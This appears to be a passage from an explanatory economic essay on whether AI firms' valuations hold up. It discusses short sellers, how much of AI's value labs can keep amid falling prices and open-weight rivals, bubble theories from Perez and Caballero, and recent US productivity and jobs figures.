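Suppose a fund with $100 million sells short 500,000 shares at $100, a position half the size of the fund. The shares are really worth $60, but the price first rises to $150. The fund has lost $25 million, and clients then withdraw a third of what remains. To bring the position back to half the size of the fund, the manager has to buy back two-thirds of the shares at $150, which pushes the price up further. When the price later drops to $60, the fund has lost $10 million even though its judgement was correct. If it had kept its whole position, it would have made $20 million.

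Short sellers had a difficult 2025. In August Andrew Left of Citron Research, who was betting against Palantir, said its shares would be expensive even at $40. The shares fell from about $174 to $156 in two days, then closed above $207 in early November. Anyone who sold short at $174 and held the position until then was down 19%.

Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, paid about $9.2 million for options to sell 5 million Palantir shares at $50 in 2027. He could lose no more than that, but the shares, then near $190, had to fall by almost three-quarters before the options expired to be worth exercising. In November 2025 Burry closed his fund to outside investors, telling them that his view of what shares were worth had long differed from the market's. He chose to close it, so this is only partly an example of Shleifer and Vishny's mechanism. Baystreet.ca's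 *Why The Big Short's Bet Against AI Might Not Pan Out* reports that he also published bets against three AI-related companies, including Oracle.

Short sellers had better opportunities in 2026. SpaceX shares lost half their value between their peak and early August, and chip shares fell by about a quarter between June and mid-October. But short sellers' results still depended heavily on timing. Someone who sold Anthropic short at its opening price of $111.50 and bought back at the lowest close would have gained 27% in less than a week. Someone who shorted it at the 20 November close of $88.30 would have lost 37% by 3 December.

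Some prominent critics of the AI boom have been cautious about betting against it, including Steve Eisman, who made his name in the 2008 crisis, according to The Information's *Why Wall Street's Big, Bad Bears Aren't Ready to Bet Against AI* (September 2026). Others have sold AI stocks short. Equibles' *Short Interest Rose in 14 of 16 AI Stocks in Early November* finds that short interest, the number of shares that short sellers have borrowed and not yet returned, increased even in companies whose prices were rising. Short sales of Anthropic grew as the first large lock-up expiry approached, according to *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*.

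Doubters can bet against listed AI companies, at a cost, so Miller's assumption that they have to stay out of the market fits private labs much better than Nvidia, whose shares are plentiful and easy to borrow. The explanations based on timing and impatient clients also apply to Nvidia, but they are harder to test because the losses they predict for many short sellers while a price is too high also occur when a price is fair and the company does well.

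## The case that AI succeeds and its investors still lose

An investor can accept the forecasts of what AI will do and still expect to lose money on AI shares. On the lost-gains view, competition between suppliers will pass most of the savings from AI to the people and firms that use it.

### Value created and value kept

Suppose an AI system can do a job that pays $100,000 a year, using $5,000 of computing power a year. If the worker moves to an equally useful job, the system creates $95,000 of value a year after computing costs. The price determines how much of that the supplier keeps. A sole seller could charge nearly the full wage, while competition between sellers might push the price down to about $6,000.

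| Per job, per year | One seller | Several competing sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $95,000 | $6,000 |
| Kept by the supplier, after computing | $90,000 | $1,000 |
| Kept by the customer | $5,000 | $94,000 |
| Value created | $95,000 | $95,000 |

Valuing the competing sellers on the $100,000 wage would overstate their revenue about seventeen-fold. It would overstate their profit even more, because a competing seller earns one-ninetieth of the profit per job that a sole seller would. The economy gains the same $95,000 whether there is one seller or several.

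The price can fall that far because a lab pays for developing a model before it sells anything. After that, any price above the $5,000 running cost helps recover the money, so a lab short of customers gains by undercutting the others. Suppose five labs each spend $10 billion a year on development and together do ten million of these jobs. If they earn $1,000 a job above the running cost, they make $10 billion between them and lose $40 billion a year after development costs, while their customers save $940 billion.

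Losses like these would drive some labs out of business, and the survivors could then raise prices if customers had no cheap alternative. Open-weight models are such an alternative. Their developers publish the trained model, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run, and it stays available even if the developer goes bankrupt.

### How much innovators have kept in the past

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus measured how much of the value of innovations stays with the innovators. Schumpeterian profits are the extra profits a firm earns by innovating. Nordhaus reasoned that if innovators keep part of the gain from a cheaper way of making something, prices fall by less than costs, and profits rise when productivity does. If rivals copy the method at once, prices fall as much as costs, and profits don't change. He estimated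 equations based on this reasoning for American businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2001.

William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. They kept about 7% at first, and he judged that this profit then shrank by about 20% a year. The 2.2% follows from those two numbers and the formula P = D/(r − g), where P is the present value, D is the first year's payment, r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. At a discount rate of 9%, an innovation that saves society $100 a year forever is worth $1,111. The innovator's profit starts at $7 a year and shrinks by 20% a year, so it is worth 7/(0.09 + 0.20), or about $24, which is 2.2% of $1,111.

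*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the estimates to major industries and again found that innovators kept very little of the gains. In a summary of the argument, the writer Antoine Buteau explains that an alchemist who learned to turn common metals into gold would expect to become rich, but gold would soon be as cheap as other metals. A pitch that multiplies the number of jobs AI can do by today's wages makes the same mistake, because those wages depend partly on skilled workers being scarce. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of the 2004 paper, suggests that part of the internet bubble arose because investors overestimated how much of the gains the new firms could keep.

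To justify its share price, Anthropic would have to keep more than this 2.2% average. Under the assumptions behind the $387 billion revenue target, its customers would save $1.9 trillion in wages and it would make a profit of $97 billion, about 6% of the value left after its costs. Nordhaus's innovators keep that much only while their innovation is new, so in 2031 most of Anthropic's customers would have to be using recent models that rivals had not yet matched. If Anthropic kept only 2.2%, it would have to create $4.4 trillion of value a year to make the same profit.

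AI labs might keep an even smaller share of the value they create than the 2.2% Nordhaus estimated for innovators, because rivals copy them faster. If the profit on a model shrank by 75% a year instead of 20%, his calculation would give the lab less than 1%. But his figure is an average over everything that raised productivity, including better management and published science, which nobody could charge for, whereas a lab can bill its customers for every use. A few companies could also keep much more than the average.

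AI's suppliers could be worth a great deal even if they kept only a small share of a very large gain. The case that AI shares are too cheap rests on a valuation of about $23 trillion today for these suppliers, which assumes that they will keep a tenth of the wages AI replaces. If they kept 2.2%, they would still be worth about $5 trillion.

### How fast prices fall

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could answer 75% of the questions in a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

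The price of a given level of AI performance falls by 66% a quarter when that level is new and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competition and better technology bring the price down.

Other estimates of how fast AI prices are falling vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of about 3-fold on one mathematics test and about 25-fold on a second. Test scores are also an imperfect guide to the cost of finished work, which includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking the results.

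A falling price does not hurt a supplier whose costs fall just as fast. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about 3% of the revenue it would otherwise have had. The loss was small compared with the fall in prices that Roodman and Bye measured, probably because many customers move to a better model instead of buying last year's at a lower price.

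Anthropic's prices could fall much further, however. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company spent $2.4 billion on running its models for customers in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.3 billion. It was therefore charging nearly seven times its running cost. If competition had forced its prices down to 20% above that cost, the same usage would have brought in $2.9 billion. Figures from the research firm Sacra imply that Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on computing in that half-year, much of it on work other than serving customers, such as developing new models. Revenue of $2.9 billion would not have covered that spending.

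### Rivals a few months behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by how long ago a closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap varies by task, and in cybersecurity it is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

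The gap between open and closed models may also be closing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models took half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. They believe that two recent open models can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue.

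Epoch AI concluded in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that a company could hardly keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. It would have to keep improving its models or offer something else, such as better integration with customers' other software.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the best closed model on a common index in September, at 60% of the price. Eight of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to many models, had open weights. This overstates the market share of open models because developers who use OpenRouter can easily switch models. In Mozilla's survey, half of developers used both open and closed models, but open models reached production less often. Mozilla attributes this to a lack of good tools.

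Labs may also be helping their competitors. Fried reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules. Some outside experts think much of this was distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. If they are right, Anthropic earned more than $1.5 billion from sales that may have helped rivals copy it.

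### Customers who can leave

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage fees, which many customers can reduce with little or no notice. According to Sacra, Anthropic has $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, less than one quarter's sales. Anthropic has itself committed to pay $69.8 billion, mostly for computing, over the year from October 2026. If it had to cut prices by a fifth and usage stayed the same, October's annualised revenue of $81 billion would fall to $65 billion, less than those commitments.

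Many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is best. The legal software firm Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product. So far such losses are small compared with Anthropic's growth. Sacra reports that Anthropic's customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much.

Anthropic also relies on rivals to reach its customers. Fried found that nearly half of its first-half revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies invest in Anthropic and rent computing power to it, but also sell competing models. They could raise their fees or promote their own products, though Amazon and Google would damage their own large stakes in Anthropic if they went too far.

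The marketplaces also complicate valuations based on revenue. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a selling cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If a customer pays $100 and the marketplace keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 in revenue but receives $80. Its revenue therefore looks larger than that of a company that makes the same sale but reports only the $80 it receives.

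### When a lower price raises revenue

Lower prices don't have to mean lower revenue, because customers buy more when something is cheaper. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage rise in usage for each 1% cut in price. If elasticity is constant, usage at a price p is kp^(−ε), where k is a constant that reflects the size of the market. Multiplying by the price gives

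revenue = kp^(1 − ε)

As the price falls, revenue grows only if ε is greater than one. A 13-fold fall in price would have the following effects.

| Elasticity | Usage multiplies by | Revenue multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 13 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 47 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 169 | 13 |

Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times as high as a year earlier. If the price of what it sold had also fallen 13-fold, the price elasticity of demand would be 2. But much of the growth came from customers who paid for work that older models couldn't do, and some probably came from rivals' customers. A price cut alone would have raised revenue less, so the true elasticity is probably lower, though nobody has measured it well.

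Elasticity also differs between kinds of work. A firm needs only one set of yearly accounts, however cheap they become, but it might test its software a hundred times more thoroughly if testing cost almost nothing. Growth in total spending on AI depends on there being enough work like software testing.

An elasticity just above one raises profit only if running costs fall as fast as prices. When competition lowers the price and costs stay the same, usage has to rise much more for profit to grow. In the $100,000 job, the price falls from $95,000 to $6,000 and the profit per job falls 90-fold. Suppliers together would need 90 times as many jobs to earn the same profit, which requires an elasticity of about 1.6. A higher elasticity would raise the industry's profit, but new suppliers could still take much of it from the existing ones.

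### The premium for the newest model

Customers pay more for the best model. Anthropic charges developers by the token, a fragment of a word, and Sacra lists its prices per million output tokens as $50 for Fable 5.1, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $10 for Sonnet 5.5. The most expensive model can still save a firm money. If a job costs $6,000 a year with the leading model and $3,600 with an open one, but the open model's mistakes cost an extra $3,000 a year to fix, the leading model is cheaper overall.

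Closed models still have advantages that could justify such a premium. In Mozilla's comparison, Claude Fable 5 was 92 points ahead of the open Kimi K3 in professional work on a chess-style rating scale, which means its work would win about 63% of comparisons between the two. Closed models are also better at finding details in very long documents, and usually come with the security certificates that large firms require.

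Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, adds that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because the leading labs' own models also get cheaper at each level of performance. Customers might therefore stay with those labs, but shareholders lose as much from low prices whether their own lab or a rival started the cuts.

A lab has to keep spending to earn the premium. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's research listing, *Our latest work*. If an open model matches each new release within three to six months, the lab must recover that release's development cost in that time or rely on customers who are slow to switch. Large firms are often slow because they must test a new model before trusting it with important work, so the premium could last longer than the technical lead.

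### Scarce computing power and Nvidia's profits

A supplier whose computers are already busy has little reason to cut prices, because it couldn't serve the extra customers. This is probably one reason prices haven't fallen closer to cost. In August 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese lab known for very cheap open models, raised its output prices 2.3-fold to 4.6-fold. Mozilla calls this the first rise in an open model's list price.

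The shortage of computing also raises the labs' costs. Anthropic spent about 58 cents of each dollar of third-quarter revenue on computing, up from 48 cents in the second quarter, largely because of costly short-notice rentals. The shortage protected Anthropic's prices but moved part of the gain to its suppliers. The shortage may not last, as Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

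Chip makers have kept much more of the gain than AI labs have. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's net profit was about 56% of its revenue. Anthropic's margin in the third quarter of 2026 was −3%, or 15% on its adjusted measure. Few companies can design chips as good as Nvidia's, and customers have built their software around Nvidia's chips. But competition is growing among chip makers too. Broadcom, which helps to make Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter than in the second, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled.

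Nvidia's profits show that competition does not pass all the gains from AI to users, which gives the fair-price view limited support. But they are not evidence that labs will keep much of those gains, because Nvidia's profits are part of the labs' costs.

### Figures that would settle the question

The most useful figure would be a lab's margin on each model as it ages. If a model's margin collapsed within a few months of an open rival matching it, labs could keep the gains only by releasing new models fast enough to recover their costs. Labs could also publish a model's usage before and after a price cut, which would give a much better estimate of how demand responds to price than total revenue does.

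Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, is useful only if companies calculate it in the same way. In its June research note, PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's private valuation of $965 billion required a gross margin of 40% to 50%, and that the company would be worth 70% to 81% less if the margin fell below 35%. PitchBook put the actual margin at about 44%. The running costs that Kahn reports would imply about 85%, but they may leave out costs that PitchBook counted.

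Revenue divided by the cost of running models for customers would be a better test of competition than total spending on computing, which also rises when a lab decides to train larger models. In the worked example, a sole seller gets $19 of revenue for each dollar of running cost, and a competing seller gets $1.20. Anthropic got about $6.80 in the first half of 2026. If computing power became plentiful and this ratio stayed near its present level for several years, the lost-gains view would be hard to defend. A steady fall towards $1.20 would be strong evidence for that view, even if Anthropic's revenue were still growing.

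## The case that overinvestment is how new technologies get built

If competition passes most of the gains from AI to its users, the people who paid for the data centres may lose money on something that benefits everyone else. Supporters of the useful-overbuilding view say new technologies have often spread this way. They accept that investors may be paying too much for AI companies, but think the world would have fewer railways and computer networks if investors had always been sensible.

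### Why sensible investors build too little

Suppose a computer network costs $10 billion to build and will bring benefits worth $15 billion in today's money. Its owner can collect only $6 billion of that, because competition holds prices down and much of the benefit goes to businesses that nobody has thought of yet. A careful investor would expect to lose $4 billion and refuse. Excited investors who expect the network to earn $12 billion will pay for it. They lose $4 billion, other people gain $9 billion, and society is $5 billion better off.

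Nordhaus's estimate that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value they created suggests that many worthwhile projects may look unprofitable to the people who could build them. But investors excited enough to fund those projects would also pay for a $10 billion network that brings only $7 billion of benefits, which leaves society $3 billion worse off. A government could cover a $4 billion funding gap for a worthwhile network and refuse to help the wasteful one, if its officials knew which was which. Supporters of useful overbuilding doubt that anyone can reliably tell them apart in advance.

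### Perez's sequence

The economist Carlota Perez gave the best-known version of the argument in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. She thinks a major group of technologies takes 50 to 60 years to spread. In the first two or three decades, which she calls the installation period, investors move money out of mature industries and into the new one. Early fortunes attract more money than the good projects can use, and a bubble forms and bursts. Governments then restrain finance, and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy in a calmer deployment period, or "golden age".

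Perez (2009), in *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*, explains how a bubble finances new infrastructure. Infrastructure usually has to cover a whole territory before it is much use, so it needs a great deal of money early and takes years to become profitable. Investors looking for dividends would not wait that long, but in a bubble investors put up the money because they hope to resell their shares quickly at a profit.

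| Technologies and starting date | Bubble | Crash | Deployment period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisation and canals, 1771 | Canal mania | 1793 | Great British Leap |
| Steam and railways, 1829 | Railway mania | 1847 | Victorian boom |
| Steel and heavy engineering, 1875 | Railways, ports and telegraphs worldwide | 1890–93 | Belle Époque, Progressive Era |
| Cars, oil and mass production, 1908 | Roaring Twenties | 1929 | Post-war boom |
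| Computers and the internet, 1971 | Internet shares, then credit | 2000 and 2007–08 | Still a question mark in 2009 |

Perez has only five cases, and chose them knowing which technologies had succeeded. The post-war boom began some 16 years after the 1929 crash, with a depression and a world war in between. The internet crash of 2000 was followed by a credit bubble instead of a golden age, and Perez largely blames governments for failing to regulate finance. In a 2022 essay, Perez gives six reasons why the installation period of information technology has lasted so long. Because the sequence can stall for decades, depending on politics, investors and governments cannot use it to predict when AI spending will pay off.

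The sequence may not apply to AI. Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, treats AI as a late stage of the computer revolution and compares it to plastics, which changed many industries midway through the age of mass production. If Perez is right, an AI crash would not by itself mark the start of a golden age.

### Waste and shared belief

William Janeway, an economist and venture investor, argues in his 2012 book *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* that people discover the uses of a new technology by trial and error, and that most of the trials fail. A careful investor wants a forecast of the return, which nobody can honestly give. Governments can pay for research without asking for a return, and speculators can end up paying for the technology's large-scale use because they expect to sell their investment to somebody else.

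In an essay that DeLong (2025) quotes, Janeway describes a long succession of "productive bubbles" in the history of capitalism. But in *Pinpointing The AI Bubble's Economic Fundamentals*, Janeway (2025) warned that speculation in AI seemed to be running ahead of productivity gains. The boom has since produced much more revenue, at least for Anthropic.

Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber make a different argument in *Boom* (2024), which the technology analyst Ben Thompson quotes at length in his Stratechery essay *The Benefits of Bubbles*. They distinguish "mean-reversion" bubbles, such as the one in American mortgages before 2008, from "inflection" bubbles, in which investors bet that the future will be very different from the past. An inflection bubble gets many companies to invest at the same time, and each company's investment makes the others' less risky. For example, internet providers and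 search engines made online shops a better idea. The shops then paid for advertising, which funded free websites that gave people a reason to buy internet access.

A modest rise in shared confidence can make projects profitable that firms would otherwise abandon. Suppose a power company, a data-centre builder and a software firm must each invest $1 billion, and each will get back $1.5 billion only if the other two also invest. If each firm thinks each of the others has an 80% chance of investing, it expects to get back $0.96 billion and does not invest. At 90%, it expects $1.22 billion, so all three invest and each makes a profit of $0.5 billion.

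Hobart and Huber's examples give less support to the case for high share prices. Stripe Press, their publisher, lists the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme among them, but governments paid for both, so no shareholders had to overpay. The two projects are evidence that people with a shared vision can build difficult things quickly. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) finds the claim that bubbles are good "somewhat true", partly because Hobart and Huber redefine "bubble" in a way that favours the claim.

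### Caballero's model of a useful boom

Pástor and Veronesi's model leaves out large-scale investment before a technology has proved itself. Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, has built a model of an AI boom around such investment, first presented in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (2025).

The model starts from the fact that a high share price makes it cheap to raise money. Anthropic raised about $107 billion by selling shares at $83 in November. At half that price, the same number of shares would have raised about $53 billion, and existing owners would have given up just as much of the company. Caballero measures valuation by q, the market value of installed equipment divided by the cost of replacing it, and assumes that

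growth of the capital stock = ψ ln q − δ

where ψ measures how strongly investment responds to valuation and δ is the share of equipment that wears out each year. If ψ is 0.5 and δ is 10%, the capital stock stays constant at a q of 1.22, grows by 10% a year at 1.5 and shrinks by 10% a year at 1.

His second assumption is that AI can keep the returns on extra equipment steady until other limits, such as power or data, set in. Normally each extra machine earns less than the one before, since there are only so many workers to use it. A delivery firm with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh van. But if the firm can also buy software that drives, each new van earns as much as the last.

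The third assumption is that AI shifts income from workers to owners of capital, who save more as they get richer. When more savings are looking for a home, investors accept lower returns. In the long run, the interest rate is

R = ρ/(1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth, ρ measures their impatience and θ their desire to hold wealth. If ρ is 8%, a rise in θW from zero to one halves the interest rate to 4%.

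Together, these assumptions mean the economy can settle in one of two states, one with little AI equipment and high interest rates, the other with a lot of equipment and low interest rates. If the economy passes a threshold between them, investors who judge returns correctly will keep building until it reaches the second state. Below the threshold, they will let the equipment run down.

The two versions of the paper differ on how an economy can cross the threshold. In 2025, Caballero argued that optimism could justify itself. Prices jump, investment follows, and the larger stock of equipment and lower interest rates make the high prices correct, unless investors lose confidence first. In the July revision, Caballero (2026) concluded that investors who judged returns correctly would never pay the prices needed to leave the first state. In this version, the boom depends on whether investors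 overestimate returns, and for how long.

In the revised model, investors start out expecting an extra yearly return of x₀, which never arrives. Disappointing results lower the extra return they expect to x₀/(1 + ht) after t years, where h measures how quickly they learn at the start. The extra return needed to keep the boom going also falls as AI spreads, and reaches zero at the threshold. The table uses 4 percentage points for x₀, and an h of 0.2 for slow learners and 0.5 for fast ones. Its values for the needed return are invented for illustration.

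| Year | Extra return needed | Expected by slow learners | Expected by fast learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 points | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 (boom ends) |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | – |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | – |
| 7 | 0 (threshold reached) | 1.7 | – |

If investors learn slowly, share prices still correct, but the equipment stays and wages end up higher, although workers receive a smaller share of total income. If investors learn quickly, prices crash and companies stop replacing equipment until the economy returns to where it started. Oddly, this implies that anything that helps investors see the truth sooner, such as Anthropic's quarterly accounts, could prevent a boom that would have left most people richer.

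Caballero does not fit the model to data, so the model shows only that such a boom is possible. A boom is also harder to sustain when equipment wears out quickly. If δ in the example above is 20% instead of 10%, q must be 1.49 just to keep the capital stock constant.

### What a crash would leave behind

Railway lines and optical fibre stayed useful for decades after the companies that laid them failed, but most large cloud companies write off AI chips over about five years. Suppose half of the $777 billion that these companies are expected to spend in 2026 goes on chips that last five years, and the other half on buildings and power equipment that last 20. If these assets lose value evenly over their lives, they will be worth about $290 billion, or 37% of the original spending, after five years. Infrastructure that lasts 40 years would keep 88% of its value over the same period.

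After a crash, the chips would still be worth having for a few years. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which implies that nearly four-fifths of that capacity was less than a year old. A crash then would leave mostly new chips, which buyers could get cheaply from bankrupt owners. A buyer who paid $2 billion for a data centre that cost $10 billion would need a profit of $200 million a year, instead of $1 billion, to earn 10%, and could charge customers less. The original owner would probably have had to cut prices too if much of the data centre stood idle, so the main effect of bankruptcy is to remove debts that might otherwise have forced the data centre to close.

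Buildings and power connections matter more in the long run. In late 2025 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company was short of space and power, and that these assets last 15 to 20 years. Amazon had added 3.8 gigawatts of capacity in a year. Ben Thompson hopes that the AI boom will restart growth in American electricity generation, which has been slow for two decades, and that bankruptcies will wipe out the cost of building it. His hope depends on whether the new power stations can serve other customers. A station connected to the public grid can, but one built for a single remote data centre may be worth little without that data centre.

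Duke University points to a smaller benefit for the grid. Oracle's data centre in Arizona has shown it can use less electricity at peak times, so a power company can serve more customers with its existing lines.

Knowledge does not wear out, although people can forget it or replace it with something better. Thompson's example is a feature that Microsoft added to its web browser in 1999 to compete with Netscape. It let a web page update without reloading, which later let people do office work in a browser and weakened Microsoft's hold on software. Trained engineers, methods for training models and open-weight models would outlast an AI crash in the same way.

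### Who pays for the boom

In Caballero's model, the owners of capital pay for the boom by spending less on themselves while it lasts, and they bear the loss when prices fall, but wages never drop below their starting level. This result depends partly on his assumptions that workers own no shares, nobody loses a job in the crash, and no lender can fail. In practice, many workers hold shares through pension and index funds, so they would bear part of the loss.

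Debt spreads the loss further. Suppose a company borrows $7 billion towards a $10 billion data centre that turns out to be worth $4 billion. The shareholders lose their $3 billion and the lenders lose another $3 billion. If the lenders had put in only $1 billion of their own money and borrowed the other $6 billion, they go bankrupt and their creditors lose $2 billion. The lenders also stop lending to businesses unrelated to AI.

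Perez distinguishes bubbles set off by the promise of a technology from those set off by easy credit. Basis Point Insight's *The AI Bubble's Shaky Math* explains that the internet crash did limited harm because, outside telecoms, the losses fell mostly on shareholders, and warns that risk is now building through credit. Levy Institute's *Minsky's Vision and the Coming AI-Induced Crash* predicts a crash that might be worse than that of 2008, because lenders outside the regulated banks have arranged much of the debt. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, conclude that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending. If such warnings are right, overinvestment might leave behind useful infrastructure but also cause a long recession, which the workers in Caballero's model never face.

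The money could also have built something else. According to Perez, British railway investment peaked in 1847 at 7% of national income. The large cloud companies' $777 billion is a smaller share, about 2.5% of American output, and they spend some of it abroad, but it uses scarce electricians, transformers and power connections. In Caballero's revised model, the interest rate rises during the boom, which in practice would make loans more expensive for housebuilders and ordinary factories.

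People who defend bubbles by pointing to the railways seldom count these costs. The Financial Times put that defence to three historians of bubbles for *Are bubbles good, actually?*, and they were less convinced. The $10 billion network in the first example seemed to leave society $5 billion better off, but it would have left society worse off if the same workers and materials could have produced homes or hospitals worth more than $15 billion.

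## Whether productivity is rising as the prices assume

Data centres repay what they cost the economy only if the firms that use them get more done. The clearest sign would be faster growth in labour productivity, or output per hour worked. Supporters of the fair-price view expect these gains to come soon enough for investors to profit. On the speculation view, claims about AI replacing workers have gone beyond any actual gains, and productivity growth will continue to fall short of what people who believed those claims expected. Supporters of the lost-gains and useful-overbuilding views also expect productivity to rise, so a surge would be evidence against the speculation view but would not show that shareholders will profit.

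### How much growth the prices need

By the earlier estimate, AI companies can earn $1.5 trillion a year only if their customers save about $7.5 trillion a year in wages. Suppose American employers make two-fifths of those savings, or $3 trillion a year, by 2031. If every worker AI replaces finds another job at the same pay, American output, now about $31 trillion, will be about 10% larger than otherwise. That would add 1.9 percentage points to annual productivity growth for five years. If none of them finds a job, employers will produce the same output with roughly 23% fewer hours of labor, which would add 5.4 points. Productivity growth has averaged 2.2% a year over the long run.

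Productivity would not need to grow as much if customers saved less than five dollars for each dollar they paid for AI, or if much of the AI revenue came out of existing software budgets.

Only a little of the productivity growth that the prices assume should be visible yet. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), and Anthropic's was about $81 billion in October. If their customers save five times what they pay, and two-fifths of the savings are in America, those American savings equal about 0.8% of the country's output. Much of that gain would have come in the past year, because Anthropic's revenue grew so fast. So even on these generous assumptions, AI might account for about half a percentage point of the latest year's productivity growth.

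### What the national figures show

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, that output per hour outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a rate near the low end of its two-year range. On 8 December the Bureau raised the figure to 2.4% in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The yearly rates for 2023 to 2025 in the table come from CME Group, and the rest from the Bureau.

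| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 (early estimate) | 2.2% |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

American productivity has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster since late 2019 than it did in the previous business cycle. But that period starts three years before ChatGPT's release, and productivity grew fastest in 2024, when AI agents had barely reached the market. It grew more slowly in the year when Anthropic's revenue multiplied. In a January note quoted by Fortune (2026), Morgan Stanley's economists called the causes of the recent surge an "open question" and suggested that it might be cyclical or reflect a habit of making more with less that companies kept from the pandemic.

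The newest quarter looks much better on its own. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% between July and September, the fastest since 2020, as output rose and hours did not. The Bureau first estimated that quarter's growth at 3.6%, so a single quarter's figure can be misleading. In March, the Department of Labor (2026) put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2%. Later revisions must have lowered that figure, because 4.9% is now the highest since 2020. The March release also included a lower estimate of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. Together with a strong fourth quarter, this raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%.

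Over the year, productivity fell 0.1% in manufacturing but rose 5.0% in companies outside finance, whose profit per unit of output rose 18.7%. This is the best evidence in the national figures for the view that AI is already bringing economic gains. However, a company's measured output includes its profits, so very high earnings at a few technology firms can raise the total even if other firms work as before.

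Building data centres inflates the productivity figures less than one might expect. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites customs data showing that net imports of large computers, mostly AI servers, reached a pace of $450 billion a year, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. An imported server counts as investment and is then subtracted as an import, so buying it adds nothing to American output. It adds to output only when somebody uses it to produce something.

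### Jobs

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, according to Rainey (2026), *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The government also lowered its job estimates for September and October by 78,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because about 178,000 people left the labour force.

The sector figures give little sign that AI caused the job losses. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transport and warehousing 13,000 and government 12,000, but language models do little of the work in hotels or warehouses. Manufacturing and construction together gained 21,000 jobs, and Rainey attributes part of the manufacturing gain to AI investment. For now the AI boom is probably adding jobs in data centre construction faster than it removes them elsewhere, though one month's figures can't show that.

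Economists disagreed about the same report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", arguing that an economy at full employment can't add many workers. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union found it shockingly weak and pointed out that hourly wages had risen 3.0% in a year while prices rose about 3.7%. If Weinberg is right, employers short of workers have a strong reason to adopt AI, and slow hiring could accompany rising productivity without any layoffs.

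Averages can hide effects on small groups. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far. But he saw signs of it replacing workers, especially younger and less experienced ones, in some sectors, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

### Why workers' share of income has fallen

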